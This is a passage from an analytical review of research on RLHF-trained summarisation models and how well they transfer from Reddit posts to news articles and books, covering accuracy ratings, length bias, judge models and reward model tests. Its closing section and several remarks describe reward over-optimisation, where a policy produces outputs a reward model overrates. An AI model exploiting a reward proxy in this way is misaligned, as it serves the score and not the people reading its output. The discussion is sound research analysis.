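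Supervised training on Reddit data did little by itself to improve news summaries. The supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the pretrained model, although the pretrained model was helped by example summaries in its prompt. Most of the improvement on news therefore came from the feedback stage. That stage also used thousands of hours of paid labelling, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend the same amount on well-written example summaries for a supervised model. The test therefore does not separate the effect of the training method from that of better data.

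The feedback-trained model paraphrased more than T5 or the pretrained model, so copying does not explain its score. About 51% of the word pairs in its news summaries appeared in the same order in the article, compared with 69% for T5 and 76% for the pretrained model. On Reddit posts, the feedback-trained model's figure was 46%. Copying made the 2019 model's summaries accurate almost automatically, but a model that paraphrases this much has more opportunities to change the meaning.

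### Adjusting the scores for length

The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's scores to estimate the effect of length. For the larger feedback-trained model, the line gives this score at 300 characters, the average length for the news-trained model of the same size:

5.25 + 0.87 × (300 − 175)/100 = 6.34

This is almost a point above the news-trained model's 5.40. OpenAI's announcement says the feedback-trained model's summaries rate higher than the reference summaries when length is controlled for. The paper says only that the model would probably do better if it wrote longer summaries.

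The estimate of 6.34 for 300-character summaries is unreliable because the model almost never wrote summaries that long. Its summary lengths had a standard deviation of 30 characters, which puts 300 about four standard deviations above the mean. If the lengths followed a bell curve, fewer than one summary in 50,000 would be that long. The same line predicts a score of 7.86 at lead-3's 475 characters, but the scale ends at 7. The smaller feedback-trained model has an even steeper line, which predicts a score of 6.58 at 300 characters, higher than the larger model's. The lines must flatten at some length, but the ratings don't show where.

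The supervised stage of training used summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so a 300-character summary would require the model to write well past the length it had learned. The extra sentences might improve coverage, but each could also contain an error.

It is safer to estimate how the longer summaries would score if they were shorter, because their lengths vary more. For the news-trained model and the references, 175 characters is only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and for T5 it is about 1.5. Their lines give the following scores at that length:

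| Source of the summary | Estimated overall score at 175 characters |
|---|---|
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 4.94 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 5.25 (actual mean) |
| Published highlights | 5.35 |
| T5 | 5.50 |

At this length, the feedback-trained model still beats the news-trained model of the same size, but it no longer beats the references. The difference of 0.10 may be noise. So whether the model "outperforms" the references after adjusting for length depends on the length chosen for the comparison.

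### Accuracy ratings on news and Reddit

All of these figures are for overall quality. Stiennon and colleagues present average accuracy ratings only in charts, one for Reddit and one for news, without printing the values. Readers who want to compare the two must estimate the values by eye or calculate them from the individual ratings, which the team released. In the text, they comment on coverage and coherence for news but do not say whether accuracy fell.

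The paper prints the ratings for a few examples, which the researchers did not select for quality. The larger feedback-trained model received 7 for accuracy on all three Reddit posts and both news articles. The smaller one received 7 on the three posts and one article, but 4 on the other article.

That article is about an airline that removed a family from a plane after their 19-month-old daughter would not sit still. The smaller model's summary ends with the claim that the incident "was later determined to have been justified". Two other models' summaries attribute that judgement to the airline, so the smaller model appears to have presented the airline's defence of its own staff as an established finding. People writing Reddit posts mostly describe their own lives, so a summary rarely has to keep track of who made a claim. News articles often quote people who disagree. The training posts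 may have given the model little practice at attributing claims, although a single example cannot show that they caused the error.

The ratings also contain at least one mistake. The pretrained model's summary of the same article calls the girl a son but received 6 for accuracy. The labeller either missed the error or did not apply the limit of 5.

### Why the references are a poor yardstick

Stiennon and colleagues say the feedback-trained model's news summaries are almost as good as the human-written references, but those references are website highlights that were never meant to replace the article.

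One printed example is an article about a Dutch technology firm that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference summary describes the robots as made of old car parts, with CCTV cameras for heads, and says they first appeared in an artist's show. It omits the firm and the event. A labeller gave it 5 for accuracy and 3 overall. The article's first three sentences, used as a summary, received 7 on every axis.

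Labellers rated lead-3 at least three points above the reference in 20 of 143 cases, and the reference above lead-3 by a similar margin in 7. Without those 20 cases, the references would gain about half a point on lead-3, closing most of the gap. The researchers also estimated that lead-3 would score 5.68 if it were as short as the references, slightly above their 5.54.

Ten of the references in those 20 cases added information, but the researchers looked at these cases because the references had done so badly, so the result does not show that half of all CNN/DM references add information. The 10 make up 7% of the 143, and the researchers did not report checking the others in the same way.

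Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) provide a better estimate in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They had three crowdworkers judge whether each summary was faithful to its article, using 100 articles from CNN/DM and 100 from XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The reference summaries averaged 0.84 on CNN/DM and 0.37 on XSUM, where 1 means that every rater called every summary faithful. Most of the automatic systems scored higher.

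Models trained to imitate flawed reference summaries learn to reproduce the flaws. Pegasus, a summarisation model fine-tuned on each dataset, scored 0.97 for faithfulness on CNN/DM but 0.57 on XSUM. OpenAI's largest instruction-tuned model in the study scored 0.97 on XSUM when given only an instruction, and 0.77 when the prompt also contained five reference summaries as examples. A model trained on Reddit may therefore have an advantage over one trained on news in such a test, because it has not learned to imitate the CNN/DM highlights.

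### What the 2020 test leaves open

The generalisation gap is how much worse a model does on unfamiliar text. Subtracting the news score from the Reddit score gives only a rough measure of it, because the two sets of scores are not on quite the same scale. Labellers of news had instructions to put less weight on a summary's purpose and, because the references were originally bullet points, on how smoothly the sentences flowed. A given summary might therefore score higher under the news instructions than under the Reddit ones.

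Because of the 512-token limit, good results on news articles may not carry over to other kinds of document either. Reporters usually put the main facts first, so a model can write a good summary from the opening of an article, and lead-3 did very well using only the first three sentences. A court ruling may give its decision on the last page, and a clinical trial report may leave its limitations for the discussion. If the limit cut off those parts, a summary could be accurate about the text the model received but misleading about the whole document.

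News was also a relatively easy kind of unfamiliar text, since OpenAI confirms that the models' pretraining data included news articles. Stiennon and colleagues take the news result as a sign that training mostly on posts about relationships did not make the models too specialised. The reward model also agreed with labellers about news summaries almost as often as labellers agreed with each other. These results support the researchers' conclusion for news but do not show whether it holds for specialist documents.

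Finally, the researchers did not count errors, so an average accuracy score of 6 could mean that every summary has a trivial flaw, or that five out of six are perfect and the sixth is completely wrong. These would have very different consequences for someone who reads the summary instead of the article. OpenAI acknowledged that its models could write inaccurate summaries even of Reddit posts.

### Summarising whole books in 2021

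In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) moved from summarising short texts to summarising whole books. They trained 6-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, while the books used for training averaged more than 100,000 words. Collecting feedback on whole books would also have been slow, because a labeller needed over 12 hours to read one and another hour to summarise it.

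The researchers therefore split each book into a series of short summarisation tasks:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens. An average book has about 200 of them.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. For context, it also receives its summaries of earlier passages, as many as will fit.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the joined text.
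4. The process repeats until a single summary is left, usually after four rounds of summarising in total.

Training followed the 2020 pipeline, but labellers wrote the example summaries. A single model handled all the levels. The 2020 labellers had favoured long summaries, so Wu and colleagues asked theirs to judge how well each summary used its length. They found that length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

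For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads. None had appeared in any stage of the model's training, but 34 were fiction, like most of the training books.

One version of the model had trained only on the opening of each book, meaning the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combines them. It had not trained on later chapters or on combining summaries of summaries. On whole books, it still did about as well as versions trained on every level of the task, so its skill at combining summaries of passages carried over. Further training on all levels made the largest model noticeably worse, and the researchers could not establish why.

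### How readers rated the book summaries

Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's, and agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries nearly 80% of the time. Because they had read the book, they could notice an omission or a wrong ending that someone comparing the summary with a few passages would miss.

In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the large majority of summaries by the best feedback-trained model fell short of the average human-written summary. Just over 5% received a 6 out of 7, which OpenAI describes as similar to that average, and just over 15% received a 5. The model still clearly outscored a supervised model of the same size.

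Wu and colleagues also tested feedback training against imitation of example summaries, which had been too expensive to do in 2020. They trained 6-billion-parameter models on opening passages of books. A model that learned from 10,000 example summaries and 10,000 comparisons between summaries did significantly better than one that learned from 20,000 examples, although a comparison took labellers about a third as long to produce as an example. With half as much data, the two methods did about equally well. Feedback training can therefore work better than imitation even when the examples are good, though this test used passages like those in the training data.

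The six nonfiction books ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th of the 40 by rating. This is surprising because labellers had skipped books without a narrative when they prepared the training data. *Caste*, a history by Isabel Wilkerson and the only test book they considered non-narrative, came second. Six books are weak evidence, but they suggest that a less familiar kind of document can be easier to summarise. Nonfiction authors often state their main points outright, while novels spread important information over many scenes and leave much of it unstated. Differences in ratings between familiar and unfamiliar documents may therefore reflect difficulty as much as unfamiliarity.

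### How errors compound between levels

A passage in *Pride and Prejudice* mentions someone asking for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage".

At the next level, the model receives this summary instead of the novel. If it repeats the marriage proposal, it is being faithful to its input. The labellers were instructed to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, so they would have had to mark the proposal as accurate. Training at the higher levels therefore could not teach the model to correct such a mistake. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the original book, but their models could not take in enough text for this.

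Even a low error rate adds up over several rounds of summarising. If a detail has a 95% chance of staying accurate in each round, its chance of being correct after four rounds is 0.95^4, or about 81%. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level, though some of that difference may come from omissions, which also accumulate.

The model's own summaries were another source of unfamiliar text. Each round of training changed how the model summarised passages, so at higher levels it received summaries unlike those it had trained on. Wu and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they found that more training on passages generally improved ratings one level up as well. Labellers agreed less often when the input summaries were less coherent, which made the feedback noisier at the levels where errors had accumulated.

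The most frequent and serious problem labellers reported was confusion between characters. For example, Finn, the narrator of the novel *In an Instant*, dies in a crash and watches over her family and her best friend, Mo. In one of the model's summaries, the crash kills Mo, and Mo then notices her mother at a wedding. Readers gave this summary an average of 1.5 for accuracy, while the best human-written summary got 7.0. The researchers chose it to illustrate a low overall score, so it is not typical.

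The model also added details to its summaries that it had learned in pretraining. One summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, mentioned characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. The researchers then tried a version of *Harry Potter* in which they had renamed many characters. The model still expanded "you-know-who" to "Voldemort", although the altered text gave him a different name. Such errors are a particular risk when a new document closely resembles a well-known one, because readers may find the added details plausible.

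Wu and colleagues advised against using their models where accuracy matters. Newer models can read a whole book at once, so audits of their summaries are a better guide to current performance. Errors can still compound when software summarises a long record in pieces and then summarises those summaries.

### Human-rated tests since 2021

Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose models on news without showing them any example summaries. The models included several sizes of GPT-3 with and without instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. The table gives the average faithfulness ratings out of 1.

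| Model | CNN/DM | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Instruction-tuned, about 350M | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Instruction-tuned, about 6.7B | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175B | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These ratings measure faithfulness directly, unlike the overall scores from 2020. Raters judged an instruction-tuned model with about 350 million parameters more faithful than a plain GPT-3 model 500 times its size. But instruction tuning can mean supervised training, reinforcement learning or both, and Zhang and colleagues had to infer how OpenAI had trained these models. They could not tell how much the human feedback contributed, or whether the tuning data included news. The scores close to 1 may also be too high, because the raters were crowdworkers, who can overlook errors in fluent prose.

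Raters judged summaries from the best of these models about as good overall as those of freelance writers, but individual raters consistently preferred one or the other. The model copied from the articles much more than professional writers did, so, as in the earlier experiments, a high faithfulness rating may be partly due to copying.

*UniSumEval* (2024) compared models on several kinds of document. Human annotators corrected a language model's judgements of whether each summary sentence was faithful. Language models' summaries were fairly faithful in every domain, but their coverage generally dropped on reports, medical literature and science fiction. For older systems, summaries with more paraphrasing tended to be less faithful, with a correlation of −0.24. For commercial language models the correlation was 0.05, so paraphrasing no longer indicated lower faithfulness. Annotators had to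 correct the automatic judgements most often for the commercial models, which suggests that these models' remaining errors were harder for software to judge. The study compares finished models, so it does not show which part of their training made them faithful.

Three later studies each lack part of the 2020 design. *Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice* (2023) had people evaluate summaries of 60 documents from six domains, but the models had only supervised training. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) used human fact-checking to evaluate a model trained on preferences, but these came from language models. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the transfer from Reddit to CNN/DM with newer models and the original human comparisons. However, they used GPT-5-nano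 to judge the news summaries and checked its judgements against people's only for question answering.

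## Experiments comparing training methods on unfamiliar documents, scored automatically

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers who compare several training methods usually score the summaries automatically. When training was purely supervised, the usual score was ROUGE. In *CDEvalSumm*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained 11 systems on each of five datasets (CNN/DM, XSUM, scientific papers from PubMed, patents and Reddit posts) and tested every version on all five. Some systems copied sentences from the document and others wrote their own.

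One comparison was between a copying system and a system that wrote its own sentences, both built on BERT, a language model from 2018. After training on Reddit posts, the system that wrote its own sentences scored 4.8 points higher than the copying system on other Reddit posts, but 20.2 points lower on scientific papers. Length may explain part of this reversal, since an abstract is much longer than a Reddit summary and ROUGE penalises a summary that leaves out most of the reference's words.

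Chen and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate the share of summary sentences that were consistent with the document. Instead of ROUGE, later comparisons of preference-trained models used a large language model to choose between two summaries, and did not check faithfulness separately.

### Absolute scores and the generalisation gap

In most of these later experiments, the judge model compares each generated summary with the dataset's human-written reference. The win rate is the percentage of documents for which it prefers the generated summary. The generalisation gap is then the drop in win rate from familiar to unfamiliar documents. The figures in this table are invented:

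| Method | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| B | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| C | 25% | 22% | 3 points |

B scores higher than A on both Reddit and news, but its score drops by just as many points from Reddit to news, so by this measure it generalises no better. C has the smallest drop only because it scores so badly on Reddit. B is still the best choice for summarising news.

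Dividing the two win rates instead of subtracting them can change which system seems to generalise better. On news, A keeps half of its Reddit win rate and B keeps two thirds, so B now seems better. Chen and colleagues used division for a measure they called "stableness", and found that it can disagree with the average score. In their made-up example, one system scores higher in every combination of training and test data, but its stableness is 84%, against 94% for the weaker system.

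Stableness also uses a different baseline from the generalisation gap. It divides a system's score on news, for example, by the score of the same system trained on news, so both scores are for summaries of the same articles. The generalisation gap compares scores on different documents with different references. A model trained on Reddit could therefore have a large gap because news is harder to summarise, or because the news references are harder to beat, even if training on Reddit did no harm.

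### Supervised training, RLHF and best-of-16

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues repeated OpenAI's transfer test with Meta's LLaMA 7B in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a supervised model on the TL;DR dataset, a reward model on OpenAI's human comparisons, and an RLHF policy with PPO and the KL penalty OpenAI used in 2020. To save computation, they left the first 80% of the layers unchanged. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts and CNN/DM articles with the reference summaries.

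Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on Reddit, followed by RLHF and then supervised training. All three did worse on news, but the order stayed the same. The drops were similar, and Kirk and colleagues concluded that none of the methods had a particular advantage in generalisation on this task. Best-of-16 dropped by the same amount as the supervised model. Because the reward model was almost as accurate on news as on Reddit, the researchers attributed the whole drop for best-of-16 to the supervised model that wrote the candidate summaries.

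The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that RLHF generalises better than supervised training, particularly when the new inputs differ more from the training data. That claim may not apply to summaries of unfamiliar documents, because it rests on a separate experiment with models trained to follow instructions. In that experiment, all the methods had similar gaps on a moderately different set of instructions, but RLHF generalised much better on instructions with several linked steps.

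The researchers also ran a summarisation test within Reddit, using five sizes of Meta's OPT models. They divided the TL;DR dataset in three ways and trained on one part each time:

- by length, training on posts of fewer than 245 words and testing on longer ones
- by sentiment, training on the more negative half
- by forum, training on the relationships forum and testing on all the others.

The quality of the supervised models' summaries barely fell when the forum or the sentiment changed, but it did fall on longer posts. A document's length may therefore matter more than its topic, at least among Reddit posts. Best-of-N generalised best on average across the three splits, and supervised training generalised worst. The scores came from a reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons, which favours methods that optimise a similar reward model.

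### How well GPT-4's choices match people's

Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people by giving it the pairs of summaries that OpenAI's labellers had compared. GPT-4 made the same choice as the labeller for 71.7% of the Reddit pairs and 65.5% of the news pairs, which is about how often two labellers agree with each other.

For each dataset and new model, two people and GPT-4 then compared 25 of the model's own summaries with the references.

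| Summaries | GPT-4 preferred the model | People preferred the model | Agreement between GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, Reddit | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Supervised, Reddit | 40% | 40% | 72% |
| RLHF, news | 24% | 30% | 74% |
| Supervised, news | 8% | 30% | 72% |

The researchers describe the agreement between GPT-4 and people as good, but it is weakest on the results that matter most for comparing the training methods. On news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the reference summaries three times as often as it preferred the supervised model's, while people saw no difference between the two models. The generalisation gap also depends on the judge. It is 32 points for supervised training and 16 for RLHF by GPT-4's choices, but 10 and 18 by people's choices, so supervised training generalises better when people judge.

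The 72% agreement rate for supervised summaries of news is only slightly above the 67% expected if the two judges' choices had been unrelated (0.08 × 0.30 + 0.92 × 0.70), because both usually preferred the reference. All of these percentages are rough, since 24% and 8% represent only six and two of 25 summaries. The sample is too small to show that people would rate the two models equally on news, and it gives little support for the claim that people would rank them as GPT-4 did.

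Even a judge that matched people perfectly would measure only what people prefer. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to choose the summary that better covered the most important points without irrelevant details, and to make the choice that most people would make. It described a good summary as "both precise and concise", but did not tell GPT-4 to look for statements that the article does not support. A method that won 60 of 100 comparisons would therefore have a 60% win rate whether all 60 winning summaries were faithful or 20 of them contained an invented detail that GPT-4 missed or gave less weight than good coverage.

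### DPO and group-invariant training

The team that introduced DPO in 2023 compared it with PPO in the same kind of test. Both methods started from one supervised version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and learned from the Reddit comparisons. GPT-4 judged the summaries against the references. With the models set to choose the most probable token at each step, the win rates were:

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap |
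|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | About 61% | 36% | About 25 points |
| PPO | About 57% | 26% | About 31 points |

DPO's lead over PPO grew from four points on Reddit posts to ten on news articles, even though PPO had also used unlabelled Reddit posts in training. With slightly more random sampling, DPO still led on news by 31% to 23%. The team treated these results as initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO.

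The wording of the prompt given to GPT-4, the judge, may have affected the result. In a direct comparison on Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when the only criterion was how well a summary covered the important information. Adding concision as a criterion raised this to 54%, which changed the winner from PPO to DPO. The team used the prompt with concision for the news articles because it had matched people's choices better, but they had checked this only on Reddit posts.

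Another group tried to improve generalisation by changing PPO itself. PPO can raise its average reward by improving on easy documents while neglecting hard ones. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, trained a classifier to sort the policy's outputs into two groups whose average rewards differed as much as possible. They then trained the policy on this objective:

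average reward − β × variance of the groups' average rewards

The second term lowers the objective when one group does much better than the other. The method also applies a stronger KL penalty to outputs in the easier group, so the policy can change more on the harder group.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the new method's summaries with those from older methods. Against PPO without a KL penalty, the new method lost 32.2% of comparisons on Reddit but only 12.8% on CNN/DM news articles. But its advantage over supervised training and DPO was slightly smaller on news than on Reddit.

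Comparing two methods directly avoids the problem of poor references, but the result depends on both methods. A method can lose less often on news because its own summaries hold up well or because the other method's get worse. The second is likely with PPO without a KL penalty, since nothing stops it from drifting away from the summaries its reward model can score accurately. The smaller advantage over supervised training and DPO is a better guide, and it provides no evidence that the new method transfers to news better than they do. People also judged the summaries of Reddit posts, and their win, tie and loss rates were within six points of GPT-4's, but the news comparison relied on GPT-4.

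### The same test with newer models

Karouzos and colleagues ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025. Besides DPO and PPO, they tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several summaries of each document and reinforces those that the reward model scores above the group's average. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries for versions of Llama trained only on Reddit data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge.

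| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 points |
| Supervised | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 points |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 points |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 points |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 points |

The three preference-trained models had almost the same win rate on news, far above the supervised model's. Their gaps between Reddit and news differ by as much as 47 points because their Reddit results differ. PPO's gap is negative partly because PPO made the supervised model worse at summarising Reddit posts. The researchers attribute this decline to unstable training.

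Karouzos and colleagues say that DPO specialises too much in its training domain. They argue that each training step reinforces whatever distinguishes good summaries from bad ones in DPO's fixed set of Reddit pairs, whereas PPO and GRPO learn from the summaries the policy is currently writing. This may explain DPO's very high win rate on Reddit, but DPO did not do noticeably worse than PPO or GRPO on news. DPO's win rate drops by more percentage points between Reddit and news than that of supervised training, but DPO keeps a slightly larger share of its Reddit win rate (65% against 61%).

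The later experiment did not reproduce DPO's ten-point lead over PPO on news in 2023. It used a different base model and a different judge, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

The pretrained Llama model had a gap of 29 points before any training on the TL;DR dataset, so much of the gap in the other rows may come from the documents, the references or the judge. The pretrained OLMo model, however, had a gap of only 2.6 points. After supervised training on both Reddit and news, OLMo had a win rate of 41.5% on Reddit and 40.4% on news. Adding DPO on Reddit preferences raised these to 87.8% and 66.9%. The gap grew from about 1 point to 21, even though the win rate on news also rose by 26 points.

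To check GPT-5-nano's judgements of answers to engineering and cooking questions, three people judged 60 items in each subject. The model agreed with them 62% to 80% of the time, while they agreed with each other 69% to 77% of the time. A further test suggests that such a judge can overlook answers that don't suit their subject. Models trained on engineering questions often answered cooking questions in the style of an engineer. When the researchers told the judge to penalise this, the models' win rates fell by three to four points.

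### Synthetic news summaries and repeated templates

In the same study, models trained on synthetic news data had the highest win rates on news. A larger "teacher" model summarised CNN/DM articles, and the researchers paired each summary with the original reference, always labelling the teacher's summary as better. Supervised training on the teacher's summaries gave Llama a win rate of 83.4% on news. Using 10% of the data worked just as well.

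Part of this gain came from the teacher's quality. When the teacher summarised Reddit posts instead, supervised training on its summaries raised the win rate on news from 36.1% to only 44.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on news, which was no longer unfamiliar text for the models trained on it.

The high win rates are weak evidence of accuracy. The synthetic pairs label the teacher's summary as better than the reference even when it contains made-up information, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that the student model inherits such errors. The test is also very close to what the pairs trained the student to do, because the judge decides whether the student's summary is better than a reference.

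The student model also learned the teacher's phrasing, which the judge did not penalise. Its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all started with "The article discusses" and then said what "the author" argues, advises or describes. An exact search found this pattern in about 10% of the student's summaries, close to the teacher's rate, but in only about 0.2% of the human references and of the Reddit-trained model's summaries.

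A fixed template is mainly a style problem, but it could also make a summary unfaithful. For example, if a news report quotes a doctor's advice, a summary that begins "The author advises" attributes the advice to the wrong person. The study did not measure how often this happened.

RLHF itself seems to have a weaker effect of this kind. Kirk and colleagues took one summary of each of 500 documents and found that the RLHF model's summaries resembled each other slightly more, in wording and meaning, than the supervised model's. Best-of-16 did not have this effect, so choosing summaries with a reward model cannot explain it. A stronger KL penalty made the RLHF model's summaries less varied and generally lowered their win rates.

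Karouzos and colleagues also measured whether a model contradicts itself. They generated 16 summaries of the same document and used a classifier to estimate whether a sentence from one summary implied or contradicted a sentence from another:

score = 1 − average(probability of implication − probability of contradiction)

A score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications. The models trained on synthetic news data scored about 0.88, while supervised models trained on the original news summaries scored between 1.05 and 1.10. The researchers take the lower score as a sign of consistent factual retrieval. But the classifier compares the summaries with each other, not with the article, so a model that gives the same wrong date in all 16 summaries could score as well as one that always gives the right date.

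## Tests of the reward model on unfamiliar documents and summaries

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy using only the reward model's scores. If a summary with an error, such as a wrong date, scores as highly as a correct one, training does not steer the policy towards the correct version. If the summary with the error scores higher, training makes the error more common.

*Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (2024) describes a new training method that beat older ones by about the same margin on Reddit summaries and on AnthropicHH, a set of conversations with a chatbot, when the reward model scored the results. When GPT-4 or people judged the results, the margin was much smaller on the conversations. The researchers attribute the smaller margin to the reward model, whose accuracy was 5.5% higher on the Reddit data.

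A reward model's "accuracy" is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the summary the labeller chose. Labellers may prefer a summary for any reason, so high accuracy does not show that the scores depend on whether a summary matches its document.

### Agreement with labellers on news articles

Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained reward models on pairs of news summaries and compared them with simple rules such as always choosing the longer summary. The table shows how often each method made the same choice as a labeller. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so no method could do well just by recognising the better model's style.

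| Method of choosing | Reddit, supervised model's summaries | Reddit, feedback-trained policy's summaries | News, news-trained model's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| Longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Higher ROUGE score | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| More copying | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
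| Higher probability under the 6.7B supervised model | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

On news, the larger reward model agreed with labellers almost as often as labellers agreed with each other. The smaller model's agreement rate is 62.4% in the paper's main text but 64.8% in its appendix. The lower figure may be a copying mistake, because it is identical to the rate for summary length.

On news, always choosing the longer summary matched labellers' choices nearly as often as the reward model did. Random guessing would match them half the time. Choosing by length achieved three quarters of the reward model's improvement over guessing on news, but only about a third on Reddit.

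The larger reward model chose the longer summary in 64.7% of the news pairs. This makes it possible to estimate how it did when it chose the shorter one. For any pair, either the labeller, the reward model and the length rule all agree, or exactly two of them do. The three rates of agreement therefore add up to 1 plus twice the share of pairs on which all three agree:

share on which all agree = (0.665 + 0.624 + 0.647 − 1)/2 = 0.468

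The labeller and the reward model both chose the shorter summary in 19.7% of pairs (0.665 − 0.468). The reward model chose it in 35.3%, so labellers agreed with about 56% of those choices. The same calculation for the supervised model's Reddit summaries gives 66%. These figures are estimates, because the published rates may not all cover exactly the same pairs. They suggest that on news the reward model was little better than guessing when it chose the shorter summary.

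Labellers may have had good reason to choose longer news summaries, since these can cover more of the article. The summaries in this test also came from a model trained on CNN/DM highlights, and they varied much more in length than the Reddit-trained models' summaries. Both the articles and the summaries were therefore unfamiliar to the reward model.

### Whether a lower ceiling explains the drop on news

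Kirk and colleagues trained a reward model on the same Reddit comparisons. It agreed with labellers on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. They argue that the reward model may not actually be worse on news, because labellers agree with each other less often about news, which lowers the highest score any reward model could reach.

A simple probability model can show whether this effect is large enough. Suppose that each labeller chooses the more popular summary in each pair with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Labellers agree 66.9% of the time on news, so p is about 0.79, and a reward model that always chose the more popular summary would match a labeller 79% of the time. On Reddit, where labellers agree 72% of the time, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 83%. The limit is therefore about four points lower on news, and the reward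 model's score is lower by about the same amount.

The explanation is therefore plausible, but the data are not enough to confirm it. The estimate of labeller agreement on news has a standard error of 4.3 points, so labellers may agree about news as often as about Reddit posts. The two test sets also contain different pairings of summary sources. Under the same assumptions, the reward model scored about seven points below the ceiling on both sets, so a better model could avoid some of its mistakes.

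### Summaries with known changes

Stiennon and colleagues changed summaries of Reddit posts in known ways and checked whether the better version got a higher score from a reward model. They did this to find out which qualities affect the model's scores, because agreement rates do not show that.

| Change to the summary | Better version scored higher, 1.3B | Better version scored higher, 6.7B | Main quality tested |
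|---|---|---|---|
| People's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% | Accuracy |
| "What should I do?" added to a story that asks for no advice | 34.3% | 74.5% | Purpose and accuracy |
| Post's title replaced by another from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% | Relevance |
| Post's first three sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% | Coherence |
| Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% | Concision |
| Improved by a labeller, making it longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | Any |
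| Improved by a labeller, making it shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | Any |

The role swap tests accuracy most directly, because it changes the facts but leaves most of the words in place. For example, "I forgot to give my boss my schedule" might become "My boss forgot to give me her schedule". The larger reward model detected 97% of these swaps. However, most of the training posts are about relationships, so it was trained on many summaries in which it mattered who did what to whom. Swapping the drug and the placebo in a summary of a clinical trial would be the same kind of error in a much less familiar setting.

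A preference that works on most of a reward model's training data can cause errors on other text. A good summary of a post that asks for advice often ends with the author's question. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories, although the posters had not asked this. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. The larger model was worse, however, at penalising a repeated title.

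When labellers' improvements made a summary longer, the larger reward model and a separate group of labellers both favoured the edited version 89% of the time. When the improvements made it shorter, the labellers favoured it 76% of the time and the reward model 66%. This bias towards longer summaries matters for accuracy because the simplest way to correct an unsupported claim is to delete it. The results do not separate factual corrections from other improvements, so it is unclear how often the bias led the reward model to favour a summary that contained an error.

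Some of the printed edits correct facts. In one summary, a friend smashes the author's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, and the author has "lost a good friend". A labeller changed this to "lost a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64, which means the reward model gave the original a 65% chance of being the better summary. Another summary said that the author did not like a girl. The labeller changed it to say that he still liked her, and the score rose by 0.64.

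The instructions in *OpenGenAlign* (2025) for comparing summaries of XSUM articles put faithfulness first, then coverage, then concision. A reward model's agreement with choices based on these priorities would be better evidence about accuracy than its agreement with the 2020 labellers, who put the essence of a post and clarity first.

### Over-optimisation

As the policy moves away from the kinds of summary that labellers have compared, it can produce some that the reward model scores too highly. Training then makes those summaries more likely, even if people dislike them. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

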